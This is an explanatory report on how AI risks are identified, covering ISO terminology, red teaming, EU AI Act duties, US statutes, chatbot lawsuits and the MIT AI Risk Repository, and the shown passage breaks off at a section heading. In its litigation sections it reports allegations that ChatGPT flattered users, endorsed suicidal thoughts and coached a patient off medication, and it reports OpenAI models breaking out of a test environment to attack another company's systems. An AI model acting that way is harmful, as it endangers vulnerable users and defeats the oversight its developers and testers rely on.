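# Identifying the risks of AI systems: methods, taxonomies and their record

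## What risk identification is and where it sits in risk management

Risk identification is the part of risk management in which people find, recognise and describe what could go wrong, before anyone works out how likely it is or how bad it would be. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have mature routines for it. AI has fewer, and they fit the newest systems badly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage of the process and finds that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose AI and were written for narrower systems. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other firms can build them into many products.

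Suppose a small company sells schools a homework tutor for pupils aged 13 to 17. The tutor is a chatbot that runs on a large developer's general-purpose model. It stores conversations so that it can pick up where a pupil left off, and it can browse the web.

### Harm, hazard, risk source, event, consequence and risk

A fourteen-year-old boy who is stuck on an essay tells an AI tutor that he can't concentrate because his father has moved out. The tutor stores the remark. A week later, while the boy is sharing a school laptop with a classmate, the tutor opens the session by asking how things are at home since his father left. The classmate reads the question and tells other people. The boy is teased for weeks and stops sleeping properly.

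| Term | Meaning | In the boy's case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Damage to people, property, rights, institutions or the environment | His distress and lost sleep, and the loss of his privacy |
| Hazard | A source of potential harm | A memory that keeps private remarks and brings them up unprompted |
| Risk source | Anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination | The memory, and also the shortage of laptops that makes pupils share |
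| Event | An occurrence, or a change in circumstances | The tutor displays the remark while the classmate is looking |
| Consequence | An outcome of the event that affects someone's objectives | The news spreads; the school may cancel its contract |
| Risk | A possible harm, taken together with its likelihood and severity | The chance that pupils suffer such exposure in a school year, and how badly it would hurt them |

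The definitions of hazard, risk source, event and consequence follow an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints in full. The official definitions of harm and risk disagree, so we have to choose between them. ISO's vocabulary defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. On this definition, if the tutoring company has not made pupils' wellbeing one of its objectives, the boy's misery is not a risk, though the cancelled contract is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) makes a similar objection, that ISO's approach centres on the organisation while the risks of advanced AI extend to society at large. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the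 probability of harm and its severity, which fits better. Ziosi and colleagues take the order of the steps from ISO and the content mainly from the safety guide.

The safety guide's definition also has a gap, because it defines harm only as damage to people's health, property or the environment. If the boy shrugs off the teasing, he has still lost control of a secret, but under this definition no harm has occurred. Much of the worry about AI concerns privacy, discrimination and damage to institutions, so the wider definition in the table is more useful here.

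Hazards also differ from other risk sources because they can do damage by their nature. Ziosi and colleagues give high voltage and pathogens as examples. Other risk sources, such as unclear decision authority or poor data, are not harmful in themselves. In the boy's case, the harm depends on a hazard and an ordinary circumstance together. An engineer who looked only at the memory feature might well approve it, because it would mostly be fine on a private screen.

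### The order of the steps

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a general guideline better known as ISO 31000, gives the usual order of steps, which Ziosi and colleagues call planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During planning, the tutoring company decides what it is assessing, for which users, and how much risk it would accept. The New South Wales Government's *Risk Management Process*, guidance for public agencies, reduces the next step, identification, to the question "What can happen and why?" In analysis, the company estimates likelihood and severity. In evaluation, it compares the estimates with the limits it set during planning, and in mitigation it changes the product or the way schools use it. Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout, and the company repeats the cycle when circumstances change.

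The labels vary between documents. The safety guide, for instance, puts hazard identification inside "risk analysis". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, merges analysis with evaluation and puts governance at the centre of the cycle.

Whatever the steps are called, each one works on what the previous one produced. If the exposed secret is not on the company's list, nobody estimates how often it will happen, checks it against the limits or designs a safeguard for it. *Risk Identification*, a guideline for institutions, notes that a risk that assessors overlook "may be excluded from further analysis". Mistakes in the later steps are easier to repair than an omission because they give a reviewer something to dispute, such as a guess that one pupil in ten thousand will suffer this kind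 of exposure when the truth is one in a hundred.

This limits what a company can claim at the end of risk management. ISO defines "residual risk" as the risk left over after mitigation, and notes that it can contain unidentified risk. A company that reports a low residual risk is therefore reporting only on the risks it thought of. An ISO/IEC guide similarly notes that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, while the guide uses it to mean protected from recognised ones.

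A plan that describes the user too narrowly can cause a team to miss risks before identification begins. If the company's plan describes the user as one pupil, at home, on a private device, even a diligent team could overlook the shared laptop. The safety guide's procedure offers some protection. Assessors start with the likely users, including vulnerable ones such as children, and then consider the intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour (lawmakers use similar language about what a developer should have anticipated). They list hazards only after these steps. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people might misuse their AI systems.

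Bengio and colleagues note that some mitigations also cover risks that nobody expected. They describe staged release, in which a developer gives a system to a few users before everyone else, and continuous monitoring. If the tutoring company had first tried its product in a single school, a teacher might have reported the problem within two weeks. Such general precautions are valuable, but the company could not have known how much they protected against a risk it had not described.

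### Working from lists and searching openly

An assessor can look for risks in existing material or search openly, without settling the categories beforehand. The existing material consists of taxonomies, which sort risks into categories; repositories, which collect individual risks from many sources; and records of past incidents. To search openly, the assessor questions experts and affected people or probes the system itself. Older industries use structured brainstorming for open searches. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for example, a team applies guidewords like "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. In a what-if analysis, the team works through prompted "what if" questions.

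For the tutor, a list would quickly supply the risks of wrong answers, harmful web content, bias and leaks of personal data. It would probably include privacy as a heading, but it takes somebody who knows classrooms to get from that heading to two boys at one laptop. Lists can also give a misleading sense of completeness, a drawback that Ziosi and colleagues take from earlier work by Koessler and Schuett.

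*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) requires developers to classify known risks with the help of the literature. Developers and outside parties must then carry out open-ended red teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for harmful behaviour without restricting the search to predefined categories. Findings go through several rounds of triage, with more thorough review as testers confirm that a problem is serious.

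Written commitments can fall well short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the documents that set out how AI companies will handle severe risks. One company's framework scored 7% for identifying unknown risks. The company promised red teaming, but only within categories it had fixed in advance, which amounts to testing against a list. The grade covers only what the company wrote down, and its staff may do more than the document promises.

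Bengio and colleagues name seven practices for identifying risks. Three of these are listing risks in a taxonomy, consulting experts and affected communities, and running bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders who report flaws. Analysts can also use a fishbone diagram to work backwards from an incident to its possible causes, or use forecasting and scenario planning to look ahead. In threat modelling, analysts map the routes by which a threat could turn into harm. The report identifies threat modelling and taxonomies as the prominent methods, and notes that Meta uses threat modelling to anticipate misuse of its models. This emphasis has a drawback, because a team that asked only what a malicious user might do would have missed the boy's case, in which nobody misused anything.

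Red teaming is not among these seven because the report places it under analysis and evaluation, although the report also says that red teams can explore new risk factors. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge the same overlap between identification and the later steps. In practice, where red teaming is classified matters less than when it starts, because if testers begin after the list of risks is closed, someone has to reopen it to add what they find.

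How to search also depends on what kind of ignorance the assessor has. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorts hazards into four groups and matches a method to each:

- **Known knowns** are hazards that people have verified and already monitor, such as the tutor's wrong answers. Measurement suits these.
- **Known unknowns** are risks that people are aware of but do not fully understand. Whether pupils who lean on the tutor for a year become worse at writing is one. The paper recommends scenario modelling.
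- **Unknown knowns** are risks that another field understands and AI testers overlook. Any teacher knows that pupils read each other's screens. The remedy is a critical review of what the tests leave out.
- **Unknown unknowns** are hazards of which there has been no prior sign. Here the paper recommends exploration with threat models that change as findings come in.

A simpler split has three parts: known risks, known uncertainties and unknown unknowns. It leaves out unknown knowns, which should be the easiest to find because someone already knows about them and the assessor only has to ask the right person. The group a risk falls into therefore depends on who is assessing it. The shared laptop, for example, could be an unknown unknown to a team of software engineers but common knowledge in the staff room.

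When a hazard is new to everyone, assessors can't consult anyone who has experience of it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many possible harms from the most advanced AI have neither occurred nor been seriously imagined, so no one can list all the relevant events, and probabilities lose much of their meaning. It proposes that analysts use structured scenarios to invent bad outcomes systematically. This should lengthen the list but can't show that it is complete, and assessors have only indirect ways of estimating how much they have missed.

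### Why general-purpose AI is harder

Traditional hazard analysis suits a bounded system with a stated purpose. The developer of the tutor's underlying model can't start from one purpose, because the same model may also draft contracts and answer medical questions for other firms. Bengio and colleagues conclude that use across so many sectors makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult. The tutoring company has an easier task because it knows roughly who its users are and what they came for. But its chatbot can still respond on subjects other than schoolwork, so a fifteen-year-old using it for help with quadratic equations can also ask about a diet or a break-up.

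There is also little history to learn from, whereas an insurer can consult decades of records on house fires. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent events that attracted public attention rather than the most probable or most severe ones. Databases also cannot include incidents that have not happened yet. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* adds that companies know things about their systems that outsiders do not, and predicts that the uncertainty will last as long as developers build AI as they do now. Whenever the developer replaced the tutor's underlying model, part of any record the company had built up would describe the old one.

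The most important difficulty for the tutor is that hazards depend on tools and setting. The model needed its memory to expose the boy's secret a week later, and it would need its browser to pass on something dangerous from a web page. Ziosi and colleagues describe regulators as increasingly looking at several kinds of risk source: a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its tools and access allow) and the context of use. They find that many companies' safety frameworks deal mostly with capabilities and propensities. Responsibility for the boy's case is similarly spread out. The developer trained a model that makes friendly conversation, the tutoring company added the memory, and the school supplied one laptop for two pupils, so none of them would have seen the whole hazard from its own position.

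Specialists run into this problem even with hazards they have discussed for years. One example is goal misspecification, in which developers give a system a goal that differs from what they want. The field treats it as a well-established hazard, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the question of whether it is a hazard in every system or only in a superintelligent system that is also scheming against its makers. If the answer depends on the system and its surroundings, a list of hazards for "AI" in general can only be a starting point.

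### What a risk register should record

The output of identification usually goes into a risk register, which is one organisation's record of the risks it has found. Bengio and colleagues describe its usual contents as the risks, their priority, their owners and the plans for mitigating them. An owner, in ISO's vocabulary, is a person or body with both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk. Ziosi and colleagues want more. The register should also document the scope and assumptions under which the assessors worked, the methods they used, and each change over time. An entry for the tutor might look like this:

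| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The tutor shows a pupil's private remark to someone else, which leads to distress or bullying |
| Sources | Stored conversations, unprompted recall, shared laptops |
| How found | Interviews with two teachers; not on the published lists that the team consulted |
| Scope and assumptions | Text only; use at school and at home; pupils may share a device |
| Existing controls | Pupils can delete stored remarks; nobody has checked how many do |
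| Priority and owner | High, pending analysis; head of product |
| Planned mitigation | No recall of personal matters unless the pupil raises them |
| Changes | Version 2: added shared devices after the interviews |

The fields for method and scope let a reader distinguish a risk that the team looked for and ruled out from one it never considered. The register should therefore record searches that found nothing, including who searched and for how long. Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low, particularly where testers had little access or few resources. The assumptions also show when an entry is out of date. If the company gives the tutor a voice, "text only" is no longer true, and everyone in the room can hear a remark that a classmate would previously have had to read on the screen.

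## Which risks the law expects to be identified

Judges and lawmakers treat a risk as reasonably foreseeable if a careful actor in the company's position would have anticipated it, whether or not the company did. If courts judged companies by their own risk registers, the companies that looked least for risks would be held responsible for the fewest.

### Foreseeability in negligence and product liability

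In negligence law, a claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm. The test is objective, so never having thought of the danger is no defence. But a defendant who knew more than the ordinary careful person has to act on that knowledge. A reasonable person may ignore even a foreseeable danger if it is very unlikely or far too expensive to prevent.

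A leading case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended during a tea break, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went exploring with one of the lamps. It fell into the hole, paraffin vapour exploded, and the younger boy was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The Lords allowed it because careful workers would have foreseen that children might play with the lamps and burn themselves, and the boy's injuries were burns.

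The foreseeable use of the lamps was to warn passers-by. Carrying one off to explore a manhole was a foreseeable misuse, because children do that sort of thing. Burning was the foreseeable kind of harm, and the claimant didn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the exact chain of events. With a chatbot, the use, misuse and harm may not all be foreseeable. A developer might accept that unhappy teenagers would foreseeably confide in its product but deny that anyone could have foreseen a death.

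Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends a lot on how broadly the court describes it. The same accident could be described as "a child gets burned", which was foreseeable, or as "paraffin vapour explodes in a manhole", which was not. Claimants' lawyers will argue for the broad description and defendants' lawyers for the narrow one.

Product liability law does not require proof of carelessness for at least some defects, but foreseeability still matters. California courts judge a product's design by its intended and reasonably foreseeable uses. In failure-to-warn cases, they ask whether the risk was known or knowable given the best scientific knowledge of the time.

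### Article 9 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to consider foreseeable risks before any harm occurs. A provider is broadly the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also estimate and evaluate the risks under intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", evaluate any further risks found through monitoring after release, and adopt measures against the risks they find. They must repeat this process throughout the system's life.

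The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose by its promotional and sales material as well as its instructions, so a firm can't narrow its duty by writing a cautious manual if it advertises the system for wider uses. Foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose, whether or not the user means any harm. It is defined much as in the ISO/IEC safety guide, but the Act adds misuse that results from interaction with other systems.

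The drafting is a little untidy, because the identification step mentions only intended use and misuse first appears in the estimation step. Providers can't estimate risks they haven't identified, so the sensible reading is that they have to look for risks from both. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, likewise reads the Act as requiring providers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse.

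Article 9 concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. This leaves out a foreseeable risk that only schools or parents could reduce. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18. Article 27 requires some organisations that use such systems to carry out a separate impact assessment.

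None of this binds providers yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the Act lists specific uses within areas such as education, so an AI system isn't high-risk just because schools buy it.

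Article 55 applies to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, they must test their models adversarially and assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks. A systemic risk is defined as one that is specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities", can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must result from either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, rights or society.

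These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

### Commitment 2 of the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Those who don't sign have to show compliance in some other way. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. Commitment 2 deals with identification, and the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the following procedure:

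1. The developer compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. It works from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples under these types include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, non-human welfare and concentration of power. The developer must take into account general research, what it knows about this model and similar ones, incidents and near misses, and information from the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body.
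2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Nature covers whether the risk meets the legal definition, and also features such as speed and irreversibility. Sources are the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, and its context of use.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic risks stemming from the model.
4. It adds four risks whatever the search has found. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.
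5. It writes scenarios in which each identified risk might materialise. The developer chooses how many and how detailed, so long as they are "appropriate".

The Code suggests sources for identifying risks, including incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and interviews with lay people. It also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, but places it under Commitment 3, which covers analysis, so developers have to go back and add what the tests find to their list of risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a process that developers repeat at major deployment decisions, so they can update the list then.

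The open search is weaker than it looks, because a developer can list a risk at the first step and drop it at the second or third. Public mental health is one of the Code's own examples, so a signatory has to consider it. But a developer could argue that a chatbot doesn't need frontier capabilities to flatter a despairing user, so the risk isn't "specific" to high-impact capabilities and isn't systemic. The compulsory item on manipulation might not cover this risk either, since it concerns large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, not a lonely teenager.

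### California, New York and the Product Liability Directive

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also regulate the most advanced models, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation after a product has harmed them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
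| Whom it binds | Developers of the largest models, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million | Broadly the same firms | Manufacturers of products, including software and AI |
| Harm in scope | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Largely follows California | Death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, loss of data |
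| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a framework; report within 72 hours | Pay compensation for defects |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers therefore have no equivalent of the Code's first step, and instead assess whether their models could cause a harm that the legislature has already described. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's text. Neither statute covers a chatbot that harms many users separately, because no single incident passes the threshold.

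Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the group it is intended for. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though EU countries may remove this defence in some circumstances.

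In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar defence in the old directive, in a case the Commission brought against the United Kingdom. It held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge in existence, whatever the manufacturer itself knew, but that this knowledge must have been accessible. The court's adviser had given the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local journal in Chinese. A European manufacturer could hardly be blamed for missing that research. The new directive also extends the relevant time to the period in which the manufacturer keeps control of the product. If a chatbot's maker updates it every few weeks, a hazard that nobody could have discovered at launch may become discoverable while the maker is still responsible.

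### The chatbot lawsuits

The largest test of foreseeability for AI so far is in San Francisco. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about harming themselves. Most of the argument concerns GPT-4o, which critics called overly agreeable and OpenAI has since withdrawn from its consumer app.

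In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers and steering committee in the ChatGPT product liability cases, an early step (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Separately, OpenAI failed to halt a suit by the family of a man who killed his mother and then himself (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Letting a suit proceed is not a finding that the deaths were foreseeable.

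Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen new complaints on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general.

OpenAI's position is clearest in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The company denied responsibility and blamed any harm on his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to NBC News, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. This argument is about how he used the product rather than the kind of harm. If a court agreed that no careful developer would have expected such use, the family would have a much harder case, whatever the chatbot wrote.

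The plaintiffs answer that the use was ordinary. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, say that for nearly three years he occasionally asked ChatGPT about homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their account that conversations about Stoic philosophy then became darker over three months, that he asked directly about ending his life, and that nobody warned the family for 23 days. They also allege that the chatbot knew his age and that OpenAI had the technical means to flag the conversations.

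The attorneys general rely more on what OpenAI knew. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they cite whistleblowers and other internal critics to argue that the company should have been aware of the dangers, and they present the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as a way of building dependence. Their main claim is that OpenAI's assurances of safety were unfounded. A state probably doesn't have to show that any particular death was foreseeable to win on that claim, so these suits may be easier to prove than the families'.

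On these accounts, OpenAI's argument looks strongest where a user deliberately got round a safeguard. But the states allege that some of the safeguards are easy to circumvent, and a firm that knows this can hardly call circumvention unforeseeable. The argument is much weaker where a user who came for homework help drifted into a crisis. Causation is a separate dispute, so a family could win on foreseeability and still lose on causation.

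California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since applied the same language to a different kind of harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a suit filed in November, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

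### Hindsight, published lists and the temptation not to look

Everyone who judges foreseeability in court already knows what happened. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 1995) measured how much this knowledge affects judgment. Of the participants who decided in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, 24% thought it should. Of those who learned that the flood had happened and judged whether the city had been negligent in not paying, 57% found it negligent. Telling people to guard against hindsight made little difference. The study concerned a bridge, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for chatbots, but the bias is likely to be at least as strong when the evidence is a dead teenager's chat logs. A firm's best protection is probably a dated record of what it searched for and why it judged a risk remote.

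Published lists of risks, like hindsight, could make the test too harsh. Researchers have described so many possible AI harms that a lawyer can find almost any harm on some list. A firm can't dismiss a well-known English-language taxonomy as inaccessible, as it might the journal in Manchuria. But a firm that has read an entry such as "psychological harm" doesn't yet know that a particular design will encourage a particular group of users in long conversations. A careful firm has to treat the entry as a reason to investigate, and whether a court should hold it responsible for the result depends on what a reasonable investigation would have found.

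A firm's own publications can be used as evidence that it knew of a risk. The family of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication before she died. Their lawyers cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for model behaviour. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the rulebook treats reproducing copyrighted text as a firm limit that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI knew how to build a safeguard for medical advice. The inference seems fair up to a point, because a company that writes a rule about medical advice has evidently thought about the danger. The lawyers' argument also gives other companies a reason to publish less.

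A firm may gain in practice by not looking for risks, even though the legal test covers what it should have known as well as what it knew. A memo describing a risk that nobody fixed is powerful evidence against the firm, and in California it can also help a claimant win punitive damages, which require proof of malice, oppression or fraud.

Developers probably gain most from not testing when a hazard is new to everyone. If only a developer's own tests could reveal the hazard and it doesn't run them, it can truthfully say in court that nobody knew. American courts limit this advantage by holding manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and imposing a duty to test. EU rules limit it further. A provider that doesn't look for risks breaches the AI Act even if no harm follows, and under the new Product Liability Directive a court can presume a defect when the manufacturer withholds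 relevant evidence.

### The law and the tutoring chatbot

The tutoring company from the previous section sells to schools, so a court would compare it with a careful seller to schools. That seller would know what any teacher knows about shared laptops, even if none of the company's engineers did. This kind of harm, in which a private remark reaches a classmate, is also foreseeable, although the exact greeting that the boy's tutor displayed may not be.

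Under Article 9, the shared laptop counts as ordinary use. Questions about a diet or a break-up are just as foreseeable, but they count as misuse because they fall outside homework help, even though the pupil who asks them has done nothing wrong. The company should also list self-harm, because after the Raine and Habib cases it could hardly claim not to have foreseen that a teenager who came for homework help might go on to talk about something else.

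Article 9 applies to the company only if its product counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses in education includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when schools use the results to steer a pupil's learning. A tutor that grades pupils and sets their next topics is probably on the list, and its duties would start in December 2027, but one that only explains quadratic equations may well not be. The developer of the underlying model has its own duties under Article 55 if the model is advanced enough, but one exposed secret is not a systemic risk, so following the Code wouldn't lead the developer to identify the boy's case.

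The new directive would give the boy only a partial remedy. His lost sleep and distress count only if they amount to medically recognised harm, and his loss of privacy doesn't count at all, so he would have to rely on data protection law for that. If he could show medically recognised harm, the company could not argue that the defect was impossible to discover, because its own register records that it found the risk by interviewing two teachers.

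## How AI risk taxonomies are organised

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers five broad types of risk to start from. Firms that want finer categories can draw on many other classifications. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five of which appeared after 2020. The documents differ mainly in the criteria they use to sort risks.

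### Sorting principles

| Sorting principle | Question | Someone who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What gives rise to the harm? | An engineer who wants to remove the source |
| Type of harm | What gets damaged? | A regulator responsible for privacy, say, or physical safety |
| Actor | Whose decision or action brings it about? | A manager choosing between retraining staff and changing the software |
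| Intent | Did anyone mean it to happen? | A security team, which deals with attackers but not with honest mistakes |
| Timing | At what stage does it arise? | A reviewer deciding what to check before release |
| Severity or scale | How bad is it, and how many people does it reach? | An executive who can't fix everything at once |

Actor, intent and timing divide the question of what causes a risk into smaller questions. Sorting risks by severity, however, requires estimating it first, which is part of risk analysis. A severity scale is therefore more useful for ranking a list of risks than for compiling one.

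Many frameworks mix these principles without making that clear. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) complain that catalogues list "dataset bias" alongside "discriminatory outcomes" and a lack of diversity in the development team. Dataset bias is a way harm comes about, discriminatory outcomes are the harm, and a lack of diversity is a possible root cause. A team working down such a list could count one problem three times, or correct the dataset and assume it has dealt with the discrimination.

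### How researchers built the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks listed in published frameworks. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain it. In April 2024 they searched the Scopus index and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. They left out classifications limited to one sector, place or kind of risk.

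The search, together with references and experts' suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts with software that learns from their decisions and puts likely candidates first. Such software can rank relevant papers too low. When the researchers were otherwise ready to stop, one of four papers they already knew to be important was still several thousand places down the queue. They switched to a different model, and the paper appeared within the first two records. They screened 7,945 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations added 31 more.

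Five of the researchers then copied each framework's categories and subcategories into the database, keeping the original wording. Each category or subcategory is a separate entry, so ten frameworks that all list privacy leaks produce at least ten entries. *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), the preprint that launched the project, lists 777 risks from 43 frameworks. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) records three expansions, of 13, nine and nine frameworks, and the total had reached 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by the time of the 2026 article. The growth reflects how much people have written about AI risk, and the number of distinct risks must be much smaller than 1,725.

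The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers code their data with an existing framework, look for themes among the items that don't fit, and revise the categories. They repeat this until every relevant item has a place. The team went through the whole process twice because some sources explained how, when or why AI becomes dangerous, while others listed hazards and harms without exploring their causes.

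To classify causes, the researchers started from a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, which separates systems that become dangerous before deployment from those that become dangerous afterwards. It also separates external causes (deliberate action, a mistake or the environment) from danger that arises within the system itself. After three rounds of changes, the team had replaced Yampolskiy's list of causes with separate questions about who or what caused the risk and whether it was an expected result of pursuing a goal.

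To classify hazards and harms, Slattery and colleagues adapted a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which has six areas. To cover most of the risks that didn't fit, they added a seventh domain for failures and limitations of AI systems, put attacks on those systems alongside privacy, and added races between developers and failures of governance to the socioeconomic domain. They accept that a borrowed framework influences how risks are grouped. They might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere if they had started from a list written for robots or medical devices.

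### The causal and domain taxonomies

The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 entries by cause. The shares are as follows:

| Factor | Shares of coded entries |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | AI system 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent: whether the outcome was expected in pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

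Under entity, "Other" includes risks that arise from the interaction of people and AI as well as risks whose cause the source left unclear. Under timing, it includes risks that span both phases as well as risks with no stated time, so a reader can't tell from the 25% how many writers thought a risk could arise throughout a system's life and how many didn't consider timing.

The shares show which risks framework writers chose to list, not where harm comes from, and the database contains no estimates of likelihood or severity. The 62% figure is probably inflated by the way people describe risks. A biased training set exists before release, but describing its effects on job applicants makes it sound like a deployment problem.

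The second taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
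| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
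| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

The two taxonomies are most useful for finding risks when a team combines them, because the combinations point to specific risks that a heading such as "privacy" does not. For example, the company that sells the homework tutor could take "compromise of privacy" and work through the causal levels. An unintended action by the AI could be the greeting that exposed the boy's secret. An intentional human action after deployment could be a classmate opening someone else's account to read what the tutor has stored. A human decision before deployment could be a developer training the next model on pupils' conversations.

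### Schemes based on harm and on several dimensions

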